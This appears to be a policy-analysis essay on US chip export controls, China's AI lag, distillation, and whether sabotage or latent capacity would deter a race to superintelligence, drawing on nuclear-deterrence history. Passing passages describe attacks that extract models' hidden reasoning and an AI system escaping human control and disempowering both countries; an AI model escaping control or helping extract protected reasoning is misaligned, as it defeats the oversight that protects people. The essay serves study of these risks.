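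On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size would take about 120 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

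80,000 Hours had called renting China's largest channel for getting American computing power, with most of the rented chips in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, planning to return with a finished model. Beijing could never have seized chips rented abroad, however, so the new rule will slow Chinese developers without reducing the number of chips available for a dash to superintelligence inside China.

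Congress may go further. By December 3, the lawmakers whose consent was needed had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense act, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The bills would let Congress block chip sales to China, require location tracking in advanced chips, and press allies to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* had already noted in early 2025 that the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted spare parts but still let their companies maintain machines in Chinese fabs. It also described how the United States delayed its ban on memory exports for months after the press reported it, giving Huawei time to stockpile.

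Enforcement remains patchy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of its chips had ended up in China. The New York Times found an empty building at one approved buyer's listed address, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards this year because these fall just under the export limits. But pressure can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

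Huawei's output, less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, cannot yet replace these supplies. Before the rule on renting, 80,000 Hours forecast that American chips would provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

### Six months behind, or thirteen

The most direct way to measure China's capability lag is to check when American models first matched the scores of the best Chinese models. By this method, 80,000 Hours estimates a lag of six and a half months, and Epoch AI's average is about seven. Both date models by public release. ChinaTalk argues in an article on pacing that this understates the American lead, because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the lag.

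It is much harder to estimate how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American models. The Institute for Progress estimates 13 months, based on the compute gap alone. It also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation.

ChinaTalk instead adds those six and a half months to the seven that Epoch AI observes, and gets 13 to 14. This is close to the other figure of 13, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both calculations use the same estimate of distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that the true figure is larger. It prefers the word "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, because Chinese laboratories gain in other ways too. An expensive specialized dataset may sell for a tenth of the price a few months after an American laboratory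 paid for it. Published research, theft and gossip also help.

At the Institute for Progress's rate of about three and a quarter months for each doubling of compute, losing a third of their compute to the November rule would set Chinese developers back about two months. The same rate gives a rough idea of what controls have done so far. If China could have bought chips freely and now had half as much compute as the United States, the compute gap alone would put it only three months behind, or six and a half months if it had a quarter as much. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without controls, but nobody knows by how much.

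Stopping distillation could matter more than any of the chip rules. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who try to extract its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defenses. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding skill, because customers still see the code it writes and the commands it runs.

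### Slower research or slower learning

Gan compares the two approaches using his model of a leader and a follower. He starts with the follower that needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, then weakens the follower in one respect at a time.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch up | Longest pause the leader could take alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
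| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 13.4 months |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 14.9 months | 15.2 months |

The middle two rows represent chip controls, and the last represents better protection of American methods. Gan cuts learning by 50% and research by only 25%, which helps explain why protection looks more effective. In the simpler version of his model, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Chip controls would also have to be severe to reach the third row, because under Gan's square-root rule, slowing research by 25% means removing 44% of the compute behind it.

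Judging by chip counts, China probably does more of its own research than Gan's follower. For a follower that needs only nine months to catch up from the same six-month lag, his formula still gives 0.6 months for a 10% cut in research but only about 0.3 months for a 10% cut in learning. Chip controls therefore become more effective relative to secrecy as China becomes more self-reliant.

None of these changes lengthens the leader's own breakout time, so tighter American controls would give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese dash without giving China more time to respond to an American one.

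### A lead as breathing room

Supporters of the controls see that asymmetry as the benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues for the largest possible lead because it would give democracies "breathing room" to slow down. Gan's table supports this, since a longer catch-up time allows a longer pause. In Gan's model, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 18% if the follower learns half as fast and the leader uses all the time this gives it to pause and do more safety research.

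ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down more than most people assume with its present lead. If American laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Giving up compute would shrink the lead more, but by less than it seems. By the three-and-a-quarter-month rule, American developers could lose half of their compute and still be about ten months ahead on compute alone.

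A longer lead also gives Washington less reason to attack. If China were level with the United States, an American president who learned of a secret Chinese project might have weeks to stop it. With China a year behind, the president could restart American research and still build superintelligence first, which is much safer than bombing a Chinese data center.

The months of lead that would let the United States pause safely would also let it dash for superintelligence safely, and China cannot tell from the chips which it will choose. China could answer an American dash by matching it or by disrupting it. Export controls make matching harder but leave China's missiles, hackers and spies as capable as before, so a Chinese government that expects to need an answer has more reason to prepare sabotage. Controls also reduce what China would lose from a war over Taiwan, because a country that cannot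 buy the best Taiwanese-made chips suffers less if the fabs stop.

### Why a promise might not be enough

Fighting is wasteful, so two governments that foresee the same result should both prefer a settlement. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why they may still fail to reach one. If power is shifting quickly, the rising side would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will compel it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining side knows this, and fighting now can be better for it than any bargain on offer if the coming shift in power is larger than what the fighting would destroy.

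Some invented numbers show how export controls could bring this about. Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that the United States will dash for superintelligence in the next few years. A dash would do China 10 units of harm if Chinese laboratories could follow closely, and 60 if they could not. Sabotage now would prevent the dash but do China 12 units of harm through retaliation and the risk of war.

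- With loose controls, China has an 80% chance of following closely. A dash would cost it 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 on average, so waiting costs 0.3 × 20 = 6. Waiting is better than sabotage.
- With tight controls, the chance of following closely drops to 20%. A dash would cost 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 on average, so waiting costs 0.3 × 50 = 15. Sabotage is better.

Washington could restore peace by persuading Beijing that the chance of a dash was below 24%, since 0.24 × 50 = 12. An American promise not to dash would be enough if China believed it, and both countries would be better off. But the United States would have to keep that promise even after gaining a lead that made breaking it safe. Inspections could help by letting China act on what American laboratories were doing rather than on what a future president might decide.

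In this example, the controls help the United States less than they hurt China. If the United States faces the same losses, and tight controls raise its chance of staying close to a Chinese dash from 80% to 95%, its expected loss from waiting falls only from 6 to a little under 4, because it was already fairly safe without the longer lead. The balance would be different if China were about to catch up, because the controls would then remove a much larger American fear of falling behind.

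Powell considered shifts of power that both sides can foresee. Gan contrasts these with a shift during a pause, which a government could miss if it watches only the published scores.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Israel acted on this kind of reasoning in June 1981, when its jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. In September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate, and Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

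The attack on Syria's reactor was the clearest success, as there is no public sign that Syria ever rebuilt it. Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor, by contrast, persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program that used enrichment instead of a reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used Iraqi sources to show that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that Iraq had not committed itself to a weapons program before the attack.

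American estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in an early leaked intelligence report, to about two years, from the Pentagon. Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors. The attacks did not end the conflict, and a new war began eight months later. Earlier covert sabotage had also done only temporary damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and usually attributed to the United States and Israel, ruined perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced.

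A Chinese attack on American data centers could delay a US dash to superintelligence but make it much more likely, as Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor may have done with Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Companies now lead American work on superintelligence, and the law gives the president only a weak claim on their staff and methods. After an attack, Congress might grant the missing powers within days, and the work would continue in secret under government control.

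All the targets of these attacks were also weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. China was in that position in 1963, when the Kennedy administration considered attacking its nuclear program and asked how the Soviet Union would react. Moscow showed no interest, and the United States did not attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. No country has bombed the weapons plants of a state that already had nuclear arms.

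*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear plants between 1941 and 2000. The most likely targets were highly autocratic states that had recently fought the attacker and had very different foreign policy goals from it. China and the United States disagree deeply but have not fought each other since the Korean War, so by these measures a Chinese attack looks less likely than the Israeli ones did.

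### Reasons for China to wait

The case for early sabotage is fragile. In the example with tight controls, changing any one assumption can make waiting the better choice.

| Change to the tight-controls example | Cost of waiting | Cost of sabotage now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 |
| China has a 50% chance of following closely | 10.5 | 12 |
| China puts the chance of a successful dash at 10% | 5 | 12 |
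| China fears worse escalation | 15 | 25 |
| Sabotage works only half the time | 15 | 19.5 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, given what happened in Iraq and Iran. In that row, China takes the loss of 12 and still faces half of the original danger.

China's recent record supports the second row, but it is a poor guide to whether China could follow a dash. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier for years with far less compute by learning from models that American companies released, and a government making a dash would probably release nothing. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower that loses this source entirely needs about 29 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that has stopped.

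Doubt about superintelligence may be the stronger reason. A government that expected superintelligence soon would hardly have left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to protect the sales of Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may instead be planning for a long contest in which it needs its own chip industry, which also implies that it does not expect the contest to end in the next two years. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), Chinese analysts accept that the gap with the best American models could last, and emphasize cheap AI for wide use. Global Times is a state newspaper, so they may partly be making the best of a shortage.

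China also has much milder ways to respond than sabotage. It could again restrict exports of rare earths, or of metals such as gallium and germanium. Days after the November rule, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and called for both countries to keep their disagreements from escalating. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. One economist told NDTV that Trump was Xi's best option, because it was others in Trump's administration who were pressing for tighter controls.

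If that is right, the bills in Congress could remove an incentive for restraint. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* observes that the bills would write export controls into law, so later presidents could not trade them away. Today, a president who wanted China to accept limits on AI could offer chips in return and withhold them if China cheated. If the bills passed, Congress could block those sales, so the offer would be worth less to Beijing.

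## Does latent capacity make deterrence steadier or weaker?

A government that discovers a rival's dash to superintelligence can start its own instead of attacking or giving way, if it has enough chips, staff and good models. A rival that expects this may see little point in going first, or may decide to start before anyone else does. Nuclear strategists have argued about the same problem since 1946, mainly when asking whether countries could safely give up their bombs.

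### Deterrence by factories

Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of March 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The planners accepted that the authority could not stop a country from seizing a plant on its own soil, so they proposed spreading similar plants among several countries. If one government seized its plants, others could do the same, and the first would gain no monopoly.

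The disarmament campaigner Jonathan Schell gave a fuller version, which he called weaponless deterrence, in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons without first creating a world government, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so several countries could always rebuild.
- A treaty could let those countries keep factories and materials at an agreed level of readiness.
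- If one of them started building bombs, the others would find out and build their own before it could win anything with its head start.
- A government that foresees this has nothing to gain from cheating.

"Factory would deter factory", Schell wrote. The third step carries most of the argument, and it depends on timing.

Michael Mazarr proposed a less radical version in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited in 1997, in which nuclear powers would take their weapons apart but keep the pieces. According to Ford, the book describes governments that store warheads away from missiles and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Gill's *Better late than never* considers such an arsenal for Britain and notes that the proposals drew a good deal of criticism.

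Under Presidents Clinton and Obama, the United States treated the ability to rebuild its nuclear arsenal as a partial substitute for weapons, though it kept thousands of warheads in service. In 1994 the Clinton administration cut the number of deployed warheads but kept others in reserve in case relations with Russia worsened. The Obama administration planned to cut the reserve too, once American factories could make new warheads more readily.

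Ford distinguishes countries that keep a rebuilding capacity on purpose from those that have one as a by-product of civilian technology. Most AI capacity is a by-product, so nobody has negotiated a level of readiness like the one Schell wanted, and each country's readiness depends on what its companies buy in a given year.

### Schelling's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling asked in a 1962 article what role deterrence would play after total disarmament. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that the new disarmament movement still had not studied the question. He once likened a country that could build a bomb to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He argued that judging such a country requires a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon.

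Schelling worried most about a major war, or a crisis that looked like the start of one. Every government would assume that the others had begun to rebuild their nuclear weapons, and would rush to do the same. The first to build a few bombs might use them on the enemy's factories while it built more, or threaten to use them unless the enemy let in teams to find and destroy its nuclear program. Schelling expected a "nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild and lists of each other's plants to attack.

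He also doubted that anyone would find out in time. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, and he thought a responsible government would keep some hidden in case others did the same. A government with hidden plutonium has already done the slowest part of the work. A developer that secretly kept a copy of a forbidden model would be in a similar position.

Another of Schelling's objections applies rather well to AI. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, an enemy can disable the weapon by destroying the warhead, the missile or the transport between them. A dash to superintelligence also needs several things at once, including chips, power, fast connections and staff, so an attacker can target the weakest.

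Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that governments would be less tempted to rearm, and less alarmed, than Schelling assumed. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, asks under what conditions states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that a rival might. Schelling thought governments might reduce the danger by announcing that they would match any rearmament at once, or by agreeing in a crisis that all sides would build small arsenals under inspection.

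Schell and Schelling agree that rivals would respond to a cheater, but they disagree about whether having the world's only nuclear weapons for a few weeks would be enough to win.

### What happened to countries that could build a bomb

No group of rivals has relied on potential weapons alone, so nobody has tested Schell's argument directly. India and Pakistan came closest before they tested weapons openly in 1998. Ford quotes James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, who said in 1993 that both could assemble weapons very quickly and that this hardly differed from having them. The two countries went through a serious crisis in 1990 without a war, but they were only days from a weapon, much closer than most latent states. In 1999, after the tests, they fought in Kashmir. It is hard to tell from their record whether assembled weapons would have worked better or worse.

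Researchers have more evidence on the separate question of whether latent capacity protects a country from ordinary threats and attacks. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) set out three competing expectations: enrichment and reprocessing plants might deter attackers and serve as a bargaining chip, do nothing until the country has a weapon it can deliver, or bring sanctions and preventive strikes. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected it to harm Iran's economy and security more than it helped.

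The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 fits that prediction, although by then Iran had gone far beyond the limits of the 2015 deal. The statistical result is harder to interpret. Countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to build such plants, so they might have faced more coercion even without them, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The sample is also small, since only about 30 countries have ever had such plants. Two years after their study, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) still wrote that "very little is actually known" about latency.

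Latency may be more useful for bargaining with a protector than for frightening an enemy. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds a "sweet spot" of capacity for countries that want concessions from Washington. If a country has too little capacity, its threat to build a bomb is empty, but if it has too much, its promise not to build one is hard to believe, and Washington gets little in return for a concession. His 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, tests this on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and places the sweet spot around the point where a country can first make its own fissile material.

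Ford gives the example of Japan. After North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to repeat America's promise to defend Japan. The Japanese foreign minister then said that because of this promise, Japan was not considering nuclear weapons. Japan had made no threat, and Rice might have gone even without the fear of a Japanese bomb, but Ford thinks that fear makes Washington more eager to reassure Japan.

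Matthew Fuhrmann, who compiled the list of enrichment and reprocessing plants, is more optimistic about deterrence than Mehta and Whitlark. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he argues that an attacker may hold back because its victim might build a bomb in response, strike with one later, or already have one in secret. He also finds that latency can provoke conflict and arms races. Researchers using overlapping evidence disagree, which suggests that the effect of latency depends heavily on the country and its enemies.

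The bargaining result probably transfers best to AI. The United States has so much computing capacity that nobody doubts it could attempt a dash, which makes an American promise not to attempt one hard to believe. The studies of deterrence are less helpful because most latent nuclear states faced stronger opponents, whereas the United States and China already deter each other with nuclear weapons. They would rely on latent AI capacity only to stop each other from attempting a dash.

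### When a state can answer a dash

Suppose one of two rivals begins a dash. It reaches the dangerous capability after its breakout time, and then needs some further lead before it can dominate the other, perhaps to design new weapons and manufacture them. The other state notices after a delay, starts its own dash, and needs its own breakout time to catch up. It can answer if:

detection delay + own breakout time < rival's breakout time + lead needed to dominate

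Suppose the delay is two months and the necessary lead is four. If both states have a breakout time of six months, the second finishes in month 8, before the first could dominate it in month 10. Both would know that starting first gains them little. If the first state could finish in three months, it would dominate by month 7, a month before the second finished.

| Breakout times | Can A answer B? | Can B answer A? |
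|---|---|---|
| A 6 months, B 6 months | Yes: 8 against 10 | Yes: 8 against 10 |
| A 6 months, B 3 months | No: 8 against 7 | Yes: 5 against 10 |
| A 3 months, B 3 months | Yes: 5 against 7 | Yes: 5 against 7 |
| A 1 month, B 1 month | Yes: 3 against 5 | Yes: 3 against 5 |

When the two countries' breakout times are equal, only the delay and the lead matter, so both countries could become much faster without upsetting this balance. A difference in breakout times upsets the balance once it exceeds the lead minus the delay, which is two months here.

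Sabotage is more sensitive to breakout speed than matching is, because saboteurs have to act before the rival finishes. If breakout takes six months and goes unnoticed for the first two, they have four months to act. If breakout takes one month, the rival finishes a month before anyone notices. So if both countries' latent capacity grows, deterrence by sabotage weakens while deterrence by matching stays about as strong. In the bottom row, though, the slower responder spends two months facing a rival that already has superintelligence, so the conclusion about matching depends on whether a rival really needs a four-month lead.

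The planners of 1946 would have wanted Washington to let China's breakout time approach its own. From the second row to the third, state A goes from being a month too late to having two months to spare, but state B's margin shrinks from five months to two as a result. American export controls instead push the two countries' breakout times further apart.

Based on the earlier chip counts, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would take about six months on all of China's chips and about 24 days on those of the five largest American owners. China would finish in month 8, more than three months after an American lead became decisive. But if Washington could direct only a tenth of those American chips and Beijing two-thirds of China's, the runs would take about eight and nine months respectively, and each country could respond to the other in time. These rough estimates cover one large run, assume equally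 good methods in both countries, and ignore experiments.

Detecting a dash to superintelligence within two months would be expensive. For two countries of equal capability, Gan finds that a pause holds only if a cheater needs a lead of at least 6.89 months to win. At his baseline price, the monitoring that governments would pay for has only a 20% chance of exposing a cheater within four months. Monitoring that caught cheaters after two months on average would cost nine times as much, so espionage would have to provide the faster detection.

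Nobody knows how long a lead a state would need to dominate its rivals. Schelling's case against disarmament implies that with bombs a very short lead is enough. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with fully automated research could leap far ahead of its rivals shortly after starting. If a two-month lead were enough, a rival that took two months to notice the dash and then moved at the same speed would be too late, however many chips it owned.

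### When the answer itself can fail

The calculation assumes that the second state's data centers are still working. A rival that planned a dash would have a strong reason to disable them first, much as Schelling expected the first country with bombs to attack the others' factories. In the example with six-month breakouts, sabotage that delayed the second state by more than two months would leave it unable to respond in time. After a six-month delay, the minimum that Delaney counts in his estimate, the second state would arrive in month 14, four months too late.

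A country that wants to be able to respond therefore needs computing capacity that survives an attack, which usually means many sites and strong defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want large, exposed sites that a rival could disable. Governments could try to combine the two approaches by leaving their biggest sites open to sabotage and spreading out the rest of their chips. But a government could use the spread-out chips to continue its own dash after losing the big sites, so each government would probably want this arrangement for itself and object to its rival having it.

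Starting a matching dash also means building something that its makers might not control, whereas a country that rebuilds its nuclear weapons in response to a cheater gets back a familiar arsenal. A second hurried superintelligence project adds another chance that a system escapes human control. If each project carried an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Delaney points out that an American system that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China.

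Fear of the extra risk from a second dash could discourage the first, since the state that dashes first would also be exposed to that risk. The same fear could make a rival's threat to respond with its own dash less believable, since in Gan's model a government would rather wait than join a race that is dangerous enough.

False alarms create the AI version of Schelling's rearmament race. A government can shorten its detection delay by reacting to weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a very large cluster raised the chance of a dash only to about 7%, so a government that responded to every such cluster with its own dash would start about 13 needless dashes for each justified one. Each would still be a real dash, and the rival would see it and respond. Waiting for better evidence avoids this but leaves less time to respond.

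### RAND's case against sabotage

Much of the published argument about stability concerns sabotage more than matching. In the same month that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, RAND published a critique by three of its analysts, including Mazarr, who had written about virtual nuclear arsenals thirty years earlier. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage would probably fail to deter a race and could make war more likely.

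Critics doubt that anyone would believe a country's threat to attack a rival's AI projects. Mazarr summarizes their argument in a later essay, saying that neither country can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a capable state could already sabotage the leading developers. Both claims can be true, because an attacker might halt one training run by disabling a single site, but the developer could restart the work on other chips. A country with more computing capacity for ordinary business has more places to continue that work.

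Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state gains little by giving in, because it loses its superintelligence program whether it halts the program or races and is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would still be useful against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, and threats aimed at fully automated research might steer it toward safer methods.

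A better reply is that a country whose chips earn money would lose less by halting than by being attacked, because it could keep renting out data centers that a successful missile strike would destroy. This gives its government a reason to yield that the managers of Oak Ridge, who had no customers, did not have. It also gives the country more reason to retaliate if it is struck. Deterrence by sabotage may therefore work better against commercial capacity than against a purely military project, but it would be more dangerous if it failed.

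RAND also objects that a state could finish building superintelligence before its rival strikes and then block the strike. Short breakout times make this more likely. If a breakout takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja forecast, the rival would have time to act, but their defense of sabotage would fail if it took only one month.

The three analysts fear most that nobody could tell when the critical moment had come. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but answer, as they do elsewhere, that the race itself is to blame.

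Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But foreign governments have had little reason to black out the United States in peacetime, so the threat may explain less of their restraint than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest.

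Mazarr's broader objection is that MAIM makes the first strike a routine instrument of policy, reversing the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower could win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja find the comparison unhelpful and say MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can verify an agreement. But states would still have the reason to strike early that Mazarr objects to.

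### Deterrence by keeping up

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would gather better intelligence on the other. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, harden and spread out its data centers, and prepare society for attacks that use AI. Frelinger and Mueller's similar plan draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

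This is close to Schell's idea, with working AI in place of idle factories. Each country would be safe because it could survive an attack and stay near the frontier. Mazarr's argument assumes that a country would need a long lead to dominate. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Even a large gain would often take years to become useful, since scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make products. If he is right, noticing a dash a few months late would hardly matter.

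He concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. If one clear threshold appeared and a government believed it faced strategic defeat, his calm assessment might no longer hold. The measures he proposes could also worry Beijing, because a country that hardens its data centers, spreads out its chips and invests to avoid falling behind is well prepared to race to superintelligence, whatever it has promised.

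Deterrence by keeping up also depends on having the means to keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their rivals' best models. Delaney similarly argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot compete in any other way.

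If Russia's breakout time were two years, then with the same two-month delay it would reach the capability in month 26, but a rival could dominate it by month 10. More American and Chinese data centers might steady relations between Washington and Beijing, but they would widen that gap. Russia could be left with sabotage, theft or a guarantee from Washington or Beijing, and it has thousands of nuclear weapons it could use to make threats while it chose among them.
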